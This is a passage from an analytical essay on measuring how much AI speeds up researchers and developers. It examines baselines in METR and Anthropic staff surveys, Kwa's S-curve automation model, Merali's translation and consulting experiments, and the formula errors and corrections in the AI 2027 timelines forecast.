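The distinction also changes how to read METR's follow-up trial. If a developer withheld a 20-hour task that she would never have done without AI, the trial became less representative of her current work but more representative of the work she would have done anyway. METR thinks the tasks in its trials probably fall between what developers would choose without AI and what they would choose with it. The estimate of 1.04 for new developers could therefore be far too low for their current work but only a little too low for the work they would have done without AI.

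### What METR asked technical workers

If people won't work without AI, researchers can still ask them to imagine doing so. METR's early 2026 survey is the most careful attempt so far. Its 349 respondents included 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders or managers of companies or teams.

METR asked about value in three ways. It asked how many months respondents would have needed without AI "to deliver equally valuable work to that which you delivered last month". It also asked them to imagine that their team must replace them with "people just like you (same skills, same knowledge)" who had no access to AI, and asked "how many copies of you would it need to hire". Finally, it asked what fraction of the value they would have delivered without AI. METR intended this fraction to be roughly the inverse of the answer in months, so someone who would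 have needed two months should answer one half. METR separately asked about speed, meaning how the time needed to complete tasks had changed.

The median answers to the three value questions were between 1.4 and 2, while the median gain in speed was 3. METR had expected the gain in speed to be higher, because people take on less valuable tasks once AI makes them quick, but it was surprised that the gap was not larger. It was also surprised that the fraction and the number of months disagreed noticeably, since both describe the same alternative of working without AI. Many people evidently can't imagine that alternative precisely enough to answer consistently.

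Respondents also answered one of the value questions for other dates:

| Date | Median gain in value |
|---|---|
| March 2025 (remembered) | 1.3 |
| March 2026 | 2 |
| March 2027 (forecast) | 2.5 |

These answers imply that respondents became about 54% more productive in the year to March 2026 thanks to better AI, or better use of it, and expected to gain another 25% in the following year. METR notes that 1.3 is close to the gain developers perceived in its first trial. But AI was slowing those developers down, so the agreement between the two sets of beliefs doesn't show that either is accurate.

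There are other reasons to doubt that the gains are as large as people reported. METR's own staff, who know that people tend to overestimate these gains, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They may have corrected for the error, but they may also have overcorrected or do work where AI helps less. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. Only two had publicly visible results from the work, and METR was confident that both had overstated their gains.

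The sample is not representative either. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those with strong views on AI may have been more willing to do so. METR removed 10 of the 359 original respondents because their answers were inconsistent or impossible. It says the strictness of this filter does not affect most of its main results, but it can change the median gain in speed.

METR tried to check the answers by asking what people would give up to keep their AI tools. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep them for one month. This suggests that people value the tools, but the figure can't be converted into uplift, because employers receive much of the value of an employee's extra output. METR suggests that researchers running a future survey could take away some respondents' AI access for a month. Respondents would then have a reason to think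 harder about their answers, and researchers could compare respondents' predictions with what happened.

METR also recommends asking managers or productivity researchers at AI companies, who might give less biased estimates than the people doing the work. A manager sees what a team delivers and may be less impressed by how quickly someone finished a particular script. But a manager whose whole team uses AI also has to imagine how the team would perform without it.

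### What Anthropic asked its research staff

The claim that AI made Anthropic's researchers four times as productive comes from an informal Slack poll in March 2026, described in Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card* (2026). Anthropic asked employees how much AI had accelerated their output over the past week, compared with having no access to any model. They could choose 1, 1.25, 1.5, 2, 3, 5, 10, or 20 or more. In a worked example, 1.25 meant producing 25% more on core team projects that they would have done with or without AI.

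The system card gives a geometric mean of about 4, but Anthropic's later report *When AI builds itself* describes 4 as the median respondent's estimate. Respondents could not choose 4, so with 130 answers the median would be 3 or 5 unless exactly half chose 3 or less and the other half chose 5 or more. The geometric mean could be near 4 even with a median of 3 if a quarter of respondents chose 10 or more. Because the answers varied widely, "about four" may not describe a typical employee.

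The question was better than critics could have known when Anthropic first published the result, because it named the baseline and its example restricted the comparison to work people would have done anyway. METR guesses that respondents to Anthropic's surveys still think of the tasks they do now, including those they took on because of AI, and so overestimate the gain. This poll's wording should have discouraged that, but Anthropic also told people that a quick estimate was fine, and someone answering in a few seconds may not apply the restriction.

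People may also base their answers on the parts of their job that AI has just transformed. A commenter on Redwood Research's post noticed that people who have just received a new model tend to think of tasks that used to take up much of their time, and overlook whatever slows them down now. Suppose a researcher used to spend half of a 40-hour week coding, and AI makes the coding 8 times as fast. The coding now takes 2.5 hours and the rest still takes 20, so the same week's work takes 22.5 hours and uplift is about 1.8. A researcher who thinks only of the coding will answer 8, or choose the nearest option.

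The poll was voluntary, and Anthropic told people to skip it if they had not used Mythos Preview in a meaningful way, so the result leaves out employees who got little from the model because they hardly used it. Anthropic considers the poll somewhat useful for tracking change over time but is highly uncertain about the number itself, partly because staff often do different kinds of work now than when models were weaker. That makes their old way of working harder to use as a comparison.

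Anthropic had also surveyed 16 employees about the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6. A commenter on the Redwood Research post points out that they reported gains from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100% and a mean of 152%, which correspond to uplifts of 2 and 2.52. The commenter divides 4, the geometric mean for Mythos Preview, by 2.52 and concludes that Mythos Preview was 59% better for productivity. But 2.52 is an ordinary mean, which is always higher than the geometric mean when answers vary, so comparing geometric means would make the improvement look larger. The ratio is also a very rough estimate of the incremental effect, because the two samples contained different people and the Opus 4.6 sample had only 16.

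Redwood's author, who had also spoken to Anthropic employees, guessed that serial uplift compared with no AI was about 1.3 with Claude Opus 4.5 and 1.55 with Mythos Preview. These guesses imply that moving from Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview multiplied speed by about 1.2. They therefore differ from the poll on both the total uplift and how much the new model added.

Anthropic did not run a separate poll on Opus 4.7, because that model was less capable than Mythos Preview. Anthropic's later system cards have no section on a staff survey. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, instead has a section on internal measures of how much AI accelerates research, and concludes that the new model's contribution is in line with current trends. The fourfold estimate describes the tools of March 2026, so it is not directly comparable with the eightfold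 rise in code that Anthropic reported for the second quarter.

### No AI, or last year's AI?

Respondents may be comparing their current tools with the ones they had a year ago, rather than with no AI, because the newer tools are the change they noticed most recently. This is conjecture, and neither METR nor Anthropic designed its survey to test it.

If the reported figures were relative to earlier AI tools, they would be incremental effects, and the total effects would be larger. For instance, if METR's median of 2 for March 2026 were relative to tools that already gave 1.3, the total effect would be 2.6. This error would counteract people's tendency to overestimate how much AI helps them, so it would be wrong to correct for only one of the two.

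Some questions allow this confusion because they don't specify what to compare AI with. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* asked how Claude affects output volume on "tasks where you currently use Claude", with answers from a significant decrease to a significant increase. One person might compare Claude with writing everything by hand, and another with using an older chatbot. The commenter's observation about new models also fits the conjecture, since people who think of what the latest model sped up are thinking of a recent change.

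The answers METR collected for different years are evidence against the idea that people always compare with the previous year's tools. If they did, the medians of 1.3, 2 and 2.5 would be successive improvements that multiply to a 6.5-fold gain between March 2024 and March 2027. It is much more natural to read them as one rising series with a common baseline. People who answered 1.3 for March 2025 also clearly counted some help from that year's tools.

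Most of METR's respondents can also remember working without AI, since they had typically programmed for years before using it. Anthropic explicitly stated in its poll that the comparison was with working without AI, although people answering quickly could have missed this.

Most respondents probably do have work without AI in mind, but they are remembering how long familiar tasks took before they had AI, when they were in practice and worked on older code. They would work differently if they lost AI today. If lack of practice has made them slower, a survey could give a lower uplift than a trial with the same people, even if everyone remembered accurately.

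Researchers could test the conjecture by randomly splitting respondents into two groups, asking one about working without any AI and the other about working with only the tools they had a year earlier. If METR's medians for March 2025 and March 2026 are right, the first group should answer about 2 and the second about 1.5. If both groups gave the same answer, respondents would not be distinguishing between the two baselines.

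## How much does the baseline change the estimated gain per unit of capability?

Forecasters estimate how fast uplift rises with capability by dividing the change in uplift between two dates by the change in capability. How much setting U0 to 1 distorts this rate depends on their data and the shape of the curve they assume.

### If every doubling adds the same percentage

The simplest model assumes that each doubling of the time horizon multiplies uplift by the same factor:

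slope = (ln U1 − ln U0) / number of doublings

In METR's survey, the median gain in value was 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026. Over roughly the same year, the time horizon of Anthropic's models doubled three times. The table shows the estimated gain from these doublings if U0 was 1.3, 1, or 0.84 (the figure from METR's trial of early-2025 tools).

| Uplift in March 2025 (U0) | Gain per doubling | Error in the slope if U0 is set to 1 | Uplift after three more doublings |
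|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 15% | 61% too high | 3.1 |
| 1 | 26% | None | 4.0 |
| 0.84 | 34% | 20% too low | 4.8 |

The last row combines a survey answer for 2026 with a trial result for 2025. If people overestimate how much AI helps them, the overestimate raises the 2026 figure but not the 2025 one, so the slope is too steep. The first row avoids this mismatch because it uses the same people's answers for both dates.

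Redwood Research guesses that the pace of AI progress would double if AI made research staff about five times as fast. Suppose the survey's figure of 2 measures that kind of speed. A forecaster who sets U0 to 1 would expect uplift to reach 5 after four more doublings, or 16 months at the past year's rate. If U0 was 1.3, reaching 5 would take 6.4 doublings, or just over two years.

The error is largest when today's tools don't yet help much. If the baseline U0 is actually 1.3, setting it to 1 makes the slope 2.8 times as steep as it should be when current uplift is 1.5, but only 23% too steep when current uplift is 4.

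### Which data need a value for U0

This error arises only when the current figure is a total effect. With a before-and-after ratio R, such as Kwa's estimate of 2.83 from Anthropic's code output, the slope does not depend on U0. It is (ln R − ln G) divided by the number of doublings, where G is the factor by which output would have risen without any change in tools. But ignoring G makes the slope too steep, by 36% if output doubled and G was 1.2.

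*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a recent forecast by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), uses such a ratio. It reports that METR estimated Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If the 80% applies to the logarithm, AI contributed a factor of 2^0.8, or 1.74, and everything else a factor of 1.15. If earlier tools had already raised the historical rate by 5%, the total effect would be a factor of 1.83 instead of 1.74.

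That correction is small compared with the uncertainty about the doubling itself. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3, which would put AI's contribution between 1.2 and 2.4. Even so, the estimate greatly changed the group's forecasts. Daniel Kokotajlo, previously the most bullish member, had given a 50% chance that AI would be able to replace all of a company's human researchers before 2029. Now every member expects this in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development.

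### If the automated share follows an S-curve

Uplift may not rise by the same percentage with each gain in capability. In February 2026, Kwa published a different model in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. It simplifies the AI Futures Project's AI Futures Model from 33 parameters to 8.

Kwa uses the simple formula for converting an automated share f to uplift, 1/(1 − f). The result is a parallel uplift, because people who no longer have to do the automated tasks are as useful as a larger staff. The share follows a logistic curve, which rises slowly at first, fastest around 50%, and then slowly again as it approaches 100%. An S-curve becomes a straight line if the share is expressed in logits:

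logit = ln(f/(1 − f)) = v × (ln E − ln E50)

E is effective compute, and E50 is the level at which AI can do half the tasks. The slope v determines how quickly automation increases with capability. Kwa assumes that 1/v is between 1.5 and 4.2, so effective compute has to grow by a factor of 4.5 to 67 to raise the share of tasks AI can do from 50% to 73%. Uplift would then rise from 2 to 3.7.

Since f is 1 − 1/U, the ratio f/(1 − f) is simply U − 1, the amount by which uplift exceeds 1. The model can therefore also be written as

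U = 1 + (E/E50)^v

When uplift is large, the 1 hardly matters, and uplift grows by nearly the same percentage with each doubling of effective compute. But small differences matter a lot when uplift is close to 1, as it probably was in 2024.

In this model, interpreting the before-and-after ratio U1/U0 still requires a value for U0, the baseline uplift. If uplift doubled from 1.05 to 2.1, its excess over 1 grew 22-fold, but if it doubled from 1.3 to 2.6, the excess grew only 5.3-fold.

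The model also cannot represent tools that slow people down. METR's estimated speedup factor of 0.84 would mean an automated share of −19%, and the logit is undefined for negative numbers. A forecaster who believes that estimate has to use some small positive share instead, and the choice of share largely determines the slope.

### Kwa's argument from the earlier share

Kwa used the S-curve to argue against some of the later dates the AI Futures Model can produce. The model predicts when AI companies will have an "Automated Coder", an AI that a leading AI company would rather keep than its human software engineers. One of the model's parameters determines whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. Changing that parameter can move the date from 2028 to 2049.

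According to Kwa, a model that puts the date so late should also have to match the growth of uplift so far. If AI now helps substantially and hardly helped before 2025, automation must be rising steeply. The argument has three steps:

1. The AI Futures Model's website gave a median uplift of 1.6 for the start of 2026. This corresponds to an automated share of 37.5%, or −0.51 logits.
2. Suppose the share was at most 20% a year earlier, which is −1.39 logits or less.
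3. The share then rose by at least 0.876 logits in a year, while the time horizon grew about 8-fold.

At that rate, the share reaches 95% when the time horizon is 14 years of human work. The AI Futures Model's median time horizon for an Automated Coder was 125 years. Kwa concluded that the model should give dates before about 2045.

Kwa worked out only the case of 20%. The same calculation for other earlier shares gives:

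| Share automated at the start of 2025 | Uplift then | Logits gained in a year | Years from 37.5% to 95% at a constant pace | Time horizon at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.43 | 0.34 | 10 | 7 million years |
| 20% | 1.25 | 0.88 | 4 | 14 years |
| 10% | 1.11 | 1.69 | 2 | 3 months |
| 5% | 1.05 | 2.43 | 1.4 | 4 weeks |
| 1% | 1.01 | 4.08 | 0.8 | 1 week |
| 0% | 1 | Infinite | 0 | No change |

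The constant pace is only for comparison. Kwa's note assumes that growth in computing power slows after 2029, while automation speeds up research. In the table, changing the uplift from 1.01 to 1.05 changes the time to 95% by about seven months. Nobody measured that uplift, and no existing trial could tell the two values apart.

Kwa's conclusion is also sensitive to small changes in the opposite direction. If the earlier share were 23% instead of 20%, the time horizon at 95% would be 125 years, the same as the median Kwa was arguing against. A 23% share corresponds to an uplift of 1.30, which is what METR's survey respondents later remembered for March 2025.

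One of the AI Futures Model's developers said that the website should have given 1.8 instead of 1.6, which strengthens the argument. With 1.8, the share at the start of 2026 is 44%, and it rose by at least 1.16 logits during 2025. It would reach 95% at a time horizon of about one year. For that horizon to be 125 years again, uplift at the start of 2025 would need to have been 1.42.

### Is 20% a safe upper limit?

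Kwa needs only an upper limit on the earlier share, because any lower share would make the curve steeper. Showing that automation can't arrive very soon requires a lower limit instead, which is much harder to find because some of the evidence from 2024 and early 2025 is compatible with AI tools having given no help.

Whether 20% is high enough depends on whether "uplift" means parallel or serial uplift. The developer pointed out that the 1.8 figure is a parallel uplift, and that the AI Futures Model takes the square root of this to get the serial uplift, which gives 1.34. By the same rule, a share of 20% corresponds to a serial uplift of only 1.12.

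In Google's 2024 trial, engineers worked 1.27 times as fast with AI. Squaring this gives a parallel uplift of 1.61 and a share of 38%, far above Kwa's limit. But if coding is 40% of a researcher's job, the trial implies a speedup of 1.09 for the whole job and a share of 16%. Kwa's f covers all AI research and development, so 16% is the better comparison for the earlier year. However, the website's figure for 2026 describes coding, so the increase from 20% to 37.5% may partly come from switching measures. Google's result is also too imprecise to be conclusive, since its interval includes the possibility of no effect.

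The developer's broader objection was that there was so little evidence about current uplift and its trend that uplift might not narrow the forecast much. They said nobody knew whether the automated share follows a logistic curve or how it translates into uplift. Kwa replied that the AI Futures Model has the same problem, because it also assumes a logistic curve for coding. The developer answered that their model uses this curve only to calculate how automation speeds up progress on the way to an Automated Coder, not to set how capable an Automated Coder must be.

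Kwa agreed that there was no hard data on uplift yet. Kwa had written in the note that a test against earlier years was probably infeasible because "automation was minimal before 2025". "Minimal" may be precise enough for a rough upper limit, but it isn't for an estimate of the slope, because it could mean 5% or 1%.

Evidence from earlier years could still rule out some of the note's simulations. Kwa draws the share for January 2026 from a range of 25% to 50%, and draws v independently. The note assumes that software efficiency grows 5-fold a year and computing power 2.6-fold, so effective compute grows 13-fold. Running the model back one year at these rates gives an uplift for January 2025 between 1.06 (lowest share, steepest curve) and 1.54 (highest share, flattest curve). Good evidence that uplift was below 1.4 then would rule out some of the slowest trajectories.

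Higher values for the earlier uplift matter most for late automation dates. In the note's sensitivity analysis, slow automation delays 99% automation until 2036 only if 1/v is above 3.6. If uplift was 1.6 at the start of 2026 and effective compute grew 13-fold in the year before, this means uplift was already above 1.29 at the start of 2025.

### The other half of the fraction

The estimated gain also depends on how much capability grew. When Kwa made the argument about the 20% share, the figure for a year's growth in effective compute was 45-fold, not 13-fold. An increase of 0.876 logits equals 0.53 logits per tenfold increase in effective compute if growth was 45-fold, and 0.79 if it was 13-fold. The second estimate is almost 50% higher, even with the same U0.

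Ignoring AI's help can distort this part of the calculation too. Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project assumed that effective compute was growing as fast as it would have with human researchers alone. But AI was already speeding up research, so effective compute was growing faster than that, and each improvement in the time horizon had taken more of it than the project assumed. The project then used the faster, AI-assisted growth in its forecast, so its predicted date for an Automated Coder was too early.

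Suppose people alone would have raised effective compute tenfold in a year, but with AI's help they raised it 13-fold, and the time horizon doubled three times. The model would estimate three doublings per tenfold increase, when the correct number is 2.7, so it would overstate the gain per unit of effective compute by 11%. The AI Futures Project says it corrected the approximation because it was increasingly false.

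### Uplift as the basis for a forecast

Six months after the exchange with Kwa, the AI Futures Project began to give uplift the most weight in its forecasts. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the uplift an Automated Coder would provide is clearer than the time horizon it would have. Their simple model, in which U − 1 doubles at regular intervals, is the same as Kwa's S-curve with logits rising at a constant rate, because the logit of the automated share is ln(U − 1).

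They estimated the rate from two surveys of Anthropic staff. The median answer was 1.25 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and the geometric mean was 4 for Mythos Preview seven months later. The excess over 1 therefore grew 12-fold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. They lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was above the long-term capability trend. Kokotajlo settled on 5 months, partly in deference to researchers who thought growth was slower.

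Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2 and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. The excess over 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings. That is 21 months at Kokotajlo's rate of about 5 months per doubling, but it would be 15 months at 3.5 months per doubling.

The answer for Sonnet 4.5 has a large effect on the rate:

| Uplift with Sonnet 4.5 | Growth of U − 1 over seven months | Doubling time of U − 1 | Growth of U |
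|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 6-fold | 2.7 months | 2.7-fold |
| 1.25 | 12-fold | 2.0 months | 3.2-fold |
| 1.1 | 30-fold | 1.4 months | 3.6-fold |
| 1 | Infinite | 0 | 4-fold |

Anthropic selected the respondents for Sonnet 4.5 from the 30 heaviest users of Claude Code, while the Mythos Preview poll was open to a much broader group. The two results are also different statistics, one a median and the other a geometric mean. If ordinary staff gained less than heavy users in September 2025, U − 1 rose even faster than the surveys suggest.

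Lifland and colleagues accept that staff probably overestimate their uplift, but argue that this affects the doubling time only if the bias has grown. That is true if people exaggerate the excess over 1 by a constant factor. If the true excess was half of what they reported both times, it still grew 12-fold, from 0.125 to 1.5. But if people instead overstate their total output with AI by 20% both times, the true uplifts are 1.04 and 3.33, so the excess grew 56-fold, with a doubling time of 1.2 months. This bias would cancel in a model where uplift itself, rather than the excess, grows by a fixed percentage.

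### Experiments that vary the model

An experiment can avoid some of these problems by giving different people different models at the same time. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024) did this with 300 professional translators, who worked either with one of 13 language models or without AI. A short text took an average of 601 seconds without AI and 414 seconds with it, so the total effect was a 1.45-fold speedup. Among translators with AI, each tenfold increase in the computation used to train the model reduced the time by about 12%. Estimating this rate requires no assumption about earlier tools, because it compares AI users with one another.

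Merali also estimated that a model trained with 10^23 operations, about the size of one used in an early call-centre study, would have given 55% of the gain from the largest model in the experiment. One trained with 10^24 operations would have given 73%. An analyst who assumed that these earlier models had given no gain would overstate the largest model's additional gain by a factor of 2.2 relative to the first model and 3.7 relative to the second.

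The rate varied between people. Translators who had been slower than the median on a first task without AI saved 21% of their time with each tenfold increase, while the faster ones saved only 5%. A rate measured on typical workers may therefore be too high for the experienced staff of an AI company.

A later experiment shows how including workers without AI can distort the rate. Merali (2025) recruited more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers for a follow-up with the same main title, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*. The main result is that each year of progress in AI models reduced task time by 8%. Merali dated each model by how many months after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 it was released, and assigned workers without AI a value of zero. The calculation therefore treats having no AI as equivalent to having a model released in November 2022.

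If a study counts people working without AI as year zero, the date of ChatGPT's release, but the model available then would already have saved them time, some of the benefit of having any AI will look like progress from year to year. Suppose a task takes 100 minutes without AI and 80 minutes with a model released either one or three years after ChatGPT. The models have not improved, but a straight line fitted to three equal-sized groups at zero, one and three years falls by almost 6 minutes a year.

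Merali's results on work quality suggest that this may have happened. On analytical and writing tasks, grades rose by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale per year of model progress when the calculation included workers without AI. Among AI users alone, grades did not rise with training computation. The 0.8-point jump from no AI to any AI could explain much of the trend, though this is not conclusive because better training methods could have raised grades without more computation.

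Among AI users, the estimated time falls by 6% per tenfold increase in training computation, with a 95% interval from 16% less time to 6% more. Merali converts this to 4.8% a year, subtracts it from the total of 8.3%, and attributes the rest to better algorithms. But only the total includes workers without AI, so the remainder may also include part of the benefit of having any AI.

The size of that benefit is also uncertain. Merali reports that AI raised basic earnings per minute by 81%, from $0.69 to $1.24. The unadjusted averages are $0.98 and $1.47, a rise of 50%. The $0.69 is the constant in a regression that adjusts for profession and task, so it probably represents one reference task rather than everyone who worked without AI. Merali's ten-year forecast of a 175% productivity gain combines the 81% with time savings of 8% a year for five years. Starting from 50%, the same calculation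 gives 128%.

Neither experiment can supply a rate for coding agents. The participants used ordinary chatbots on tasks that took about ten minutes in the first experiment and 26 in the second, and none of the tasks was software development.

Epoch AI studied the contributions of 41 core developers to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It used AI models to estimate how long each set of changes would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. By these estimates, the share of the developers' working days that contained more than 24 hours' worth of work rose from 2% in the second quarter of 2025 to 8% a year later. Epoch AI estimated both quarters against the same no-AI baseline, so it did not have to assume that the earlier tools gave no help.

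If daily output follows a log-normal distribution in which one standard deviation is a factor of two, raising every day's output by 57% is enough to increase the share of these exceptional days from 2% to 8%. The fourfold rise therefore does not mean that uplift quadrupled. Epoch AI treats its estimates as an upper bound on time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently. Converting the estimates into a gain per unit of capability would require the average for each quarter and an estimate of how much of that work the developers would have done without AI.

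## How did the choice of baseline enter the AI 2027 forecast?

AI 2027 is a scenario from April 2025 in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and soon surpass people at every kind of mental work. Its authors supported it with a timelines model, which simulates when a leading AI company would have a "superhuman coder". AI speeds up research before that point, so the model needed a figure for how much AI was already helping. The forecasters estimated this speedup relative to work without AI, but the model applied it to the pace of research in 2024, when researchers already used chatbots. A separate mistake in how the code calculated the growth of AI's help affected the forecast more.

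### Months at the 2024 pace

In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) define a superhuman coder by what a company could do with 5% of its computing power. The company could run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, and each agent would finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

The simpler of the forecast's two models extends the trend in time horizons. It starts at 15 minutes, the length of task that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could complete with 80% reliability, and the first doubling takes 4.5 months. Lifland's median estimate of the time horizon a superhuman coder needs was 10 years of human work, or 20,000 hours. Reaching it takes about 16 doublings, or 73 months if every doubling took 4.5 months. If each doubling took 10% less time than the last, which Lifland considered just as likely, it would take 37 months.

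Each of these months stands for the progress that AI made in one calendar month at the 2024 pace. If progress speeds up to 1.5 times that pace, a company gets through 60 of them in 40 calendar months.

Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that half of the progress in 2024 came from better algorithms and half from more computing power, and their model applies AI's speedup only to the algorithms. A multiplier of 3 on algorithmic progress therefore gives an overall pace of (3 + 1)/2, or twice the 2024 pace. The simulation advances one day at a time and raises the multiplier as AI gets closer to a superhuman coder.

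The multiplier starts at about 1.1 and ends at 8.5 in Lifland's version or 5.5 in Jurkovic's. The end values are guesses, and Lifland's 80% interval runs from 2.5 to 40. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) explain a similar guess in *Takeoff Forecast*. They suppose that a superhuman coder makes coding about 100 times as fast, but that researchers still have to wait for experiments. They therefore count much smaller gains, such as a factor of 1.5 to 3 from concentrating chips on the most important project and 1.2 to 2 from wasting less computation on faulty experiments. All the gains together come to about 5.8, and they settled on 5.

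### Counting the tools of 2024 twice

The 1.1 comes from Jurkovic's guess that chatbots and code completion from 2022–2024 made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster than it would have been if researchers had not used them. The geometric mean of that range is 9.5%, which gives a total-effect multiplier of about 1.1.

The model then multiplied the 2024 pace by 1.1. This counted the help from 2024's tools twice, because both the 2024 pace and the multiplier included it. The forecasters later estimated that AI sped up progress by a factor of 1.03 to 1.08 during 2024. If AI made progress 1.1 times as fast in April 2025 as it would have been without AI, progress was 1.02 to 1.07 times as fast as in 2024 (1.1/1.08 and 1.1/1.03).

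Lifland and Jurkovic avoided this in their second model, which forecasts when AI will match the best people on a set of AI research tasks called RE-Bench, and how long the remaining steps will take. They guessed that algorithmic progress would by then be 5% to 60% faster than in 2024, which is also the baseline for the model's unit. But it is easy to misread the two ranges as one series, in which AI's contribution grows from 9.5% to 17% (the geometric mean of 5% and 60%). If AI multiplied the pace of progress by 1.055 in 2024, the later speedup is about 24% when measured against no AI.

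The baseline for the end value is less clear. Kokotajlo and Lifland first define the multiplier as the speed of progress with AI compared with the speed without it. Their more detailed definition compares a week of work with AI to several weeks with "no post-2024 AIs", which would let the comparison group keep the tools of 2024. The difference hardly matters for the end value, because dividing 8.5 by 1.055 gives 8.1, and the value could be anywhere from 2.5 to 40. The same correction to the starting value cuts the gain from 10% to about 4%.

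### How the multiplier grew

The other mistake concerns the values between 1.1 and 8.5. Let x be the fraction of the necessary progress that AI has already made. The published code used

multiplier = 1.1 × (8.5/1.1)^x

Lifland had meant to use

multiplier = 1 + 0.1 × (7.5/0.1)^x

In both formulas, the multiplier starts at 1.1 and ends at 8.5. The published formula increases the whole multiplier by a constant percentage, while the intended one increases only the gain above 1 that way, because Lifland thought it about equally difficult to double a speedup of any size, whether from 5% to 10% or from 50% to 100%. More of the growth therefore comes late in the intended formula. Halfway to a superhuman coder, the published formula gives a multiplier of 3.06 and the intended one 1.87, so the overall pace is 2.03 or 1.43 times the 2024 pace, respectively.

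A simplified calculation that ignores uncertainty about all the inputs shows how much each mistake matters. Suppose a superhuman coder is 60 months away at the 2024 pace, roughly the median in the original model.

| Version | Multiplier at the start | Multiplier halfway | Calendar months needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI gives no further help | 1 | 1 | 60 |
| Published formula | 1.1 | 3.06 | 31 |
| Intended formula | 1.1 | 1.87 | 39 |
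| Intended formula, all values divided by 1.055 | 1.04 | 1.77 | 40 |
| Intended formula, from 1.04 to 8.5 | 1.04 | 1.57 | 42 |

Correcting the formula adds about eight months. When the forecasters corrected it in the full simulation, the median date moved by nine months. That figure doesn't include the effect of double counting 2024's tools, for which they published no separate estimate. Judging by the last two rows, correcting this too would add only one month if 8.5 is relative to no AI, or three months if it is already relative to 2024's tools.

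### Running the model backwards

The mistake in the formula came to light because titotal, a computational physicist who writes online under that name, checked what the model implied about the past. The formula also works for negative values of x, so in a critique published in June 2025, titotal used it to calculate the pace of progress in earlier years. With Jurkovic's inputs, the overall pace in 2022 came out at around 0.6 times the 2024 pace. That would mean AI had raised the pace by well over half within about three years, far more than the 3% to 30% that Jurkovic had guessed.

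The 60-month example gives similar results for the multiplier on algorithmic progress:

| Months of progress before April 2025 | Published formula | Intended formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 12 | 0.73 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 0.49 | 1.02 |

If the baseline is no AI, a multiplier of 0.73 means AI tools were slowing research down considerably, which the forecasters did not believe. If the baseline is the 2024 pace, a multiplier slightly below 1 would be reasonable for a year before AI tools, or about 0.95 if AI sped up research by a factor of 1.055 in 2024. But the point 12 months of progress before April 2025 falls in early 2024, when the multiplier relative to the 2024 pace should have been close to 1. The published formula is therefore wrong with either baseline.

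titotal also showed that no choice of starting value could rescue it. For the formula to give 1 in 2022 and 1.1 in 2025, the multiplier for a superhuman coder would have to be only 1.17. A quantity that grows by a constant percentage can't stay near 1 for years and then reach 8.5 soon afterwards, whereas the gain above 1 can grow from almost nothing to 7.5 in that way.

In their reply, the forecasters agreed that the past values made no sense and traced them to the code. They then tested the intended formula. Before looking at its results, they collected their estimates of how much past models had helped, which were 1.03 to 1.08 for 2024. They set the multiplier to 1.09 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 8.5 after another 60 months of progress, and judged that the resulting values for earlier models matched their estimates within the uncertainty.

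This test is good for exposing a broken formula but provides little evidence about the future. In the 60-month example, the intended formula gives 1.04 for early 2024 with a superhuman coder multiplier of 8.5. It would give 1.05 with a multiplier of 3 and 1.03 with a multiplier of 20. All three results are consistent with the forecasters' estimates for 2024.

Calculating the end value from past estimates is no easier. The forecasters also drew the curve through their estimates of 1.0008 for GPT-3, a 2020 model, and 1.09 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If progress was steady over the 57 months between the two models, extending this curve by 60 months gives a multiplier of about 14. The result is about 7 if GPT-3's multiplier was instead 1.0016, a difference of 0.08% in the pace of research that nobody could have measured in 2020.

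The forecasters also projected time horizons backwards. The wrong multiplier had made modelled past progress too slow, so the version in which doublings get quicker fitted METR's older measurements poorly. The correction made it fit much better, but the forecasters admitted that this was largely luck, since they had not tried projecting backwards before publication. The correction also made the version in which every doubling takes the same time fit the earliest models worse. The forecasters give such tests limited weight because there are few measurements, and METR combined three different sets of tasks to get them.

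### From August 2027 to November 2029

With Lifland's inputs, the original model's median date for a superhuman coder was August 2027. After all the corrections that the critics titotal and Peter Johnson and the forecasters themselves had suggested, the median was November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

Most of this 27-month shift came from changes other than the interpolation. In May 2025, before titotal's critique, Lifland had already moved the median to February 2029. The largest change, accounting for diminishing returns, added about 13 months. In the original model, if AI permanently doubled the speed of research, algorithms would keep improving twice as fast. In the revised version, each further improvement takes more research than the last, so a constant speedup gradually achieves less.

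titotal's objections also went well beyond the multiplier. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, even infinitely many doublings take only 45 months in total. The time horizon then becomes infinite after 45 months at the 2024 pace, whether it starts at 15 minutes or 15 nanoseconds. The forecasters replied that anyone who lowers the starting time horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because how hard the next doubling is depends on what AI can already do. This answers the example with nanoseconds, but it doesn't show that 10% is the right number. titotal fitted two curves to METR's data almost equally well, one of which reached infinity by 2030 while the other reached only a few months. The forecasters agreed that the data allow both, and said that they rely more on conceptual arguments.

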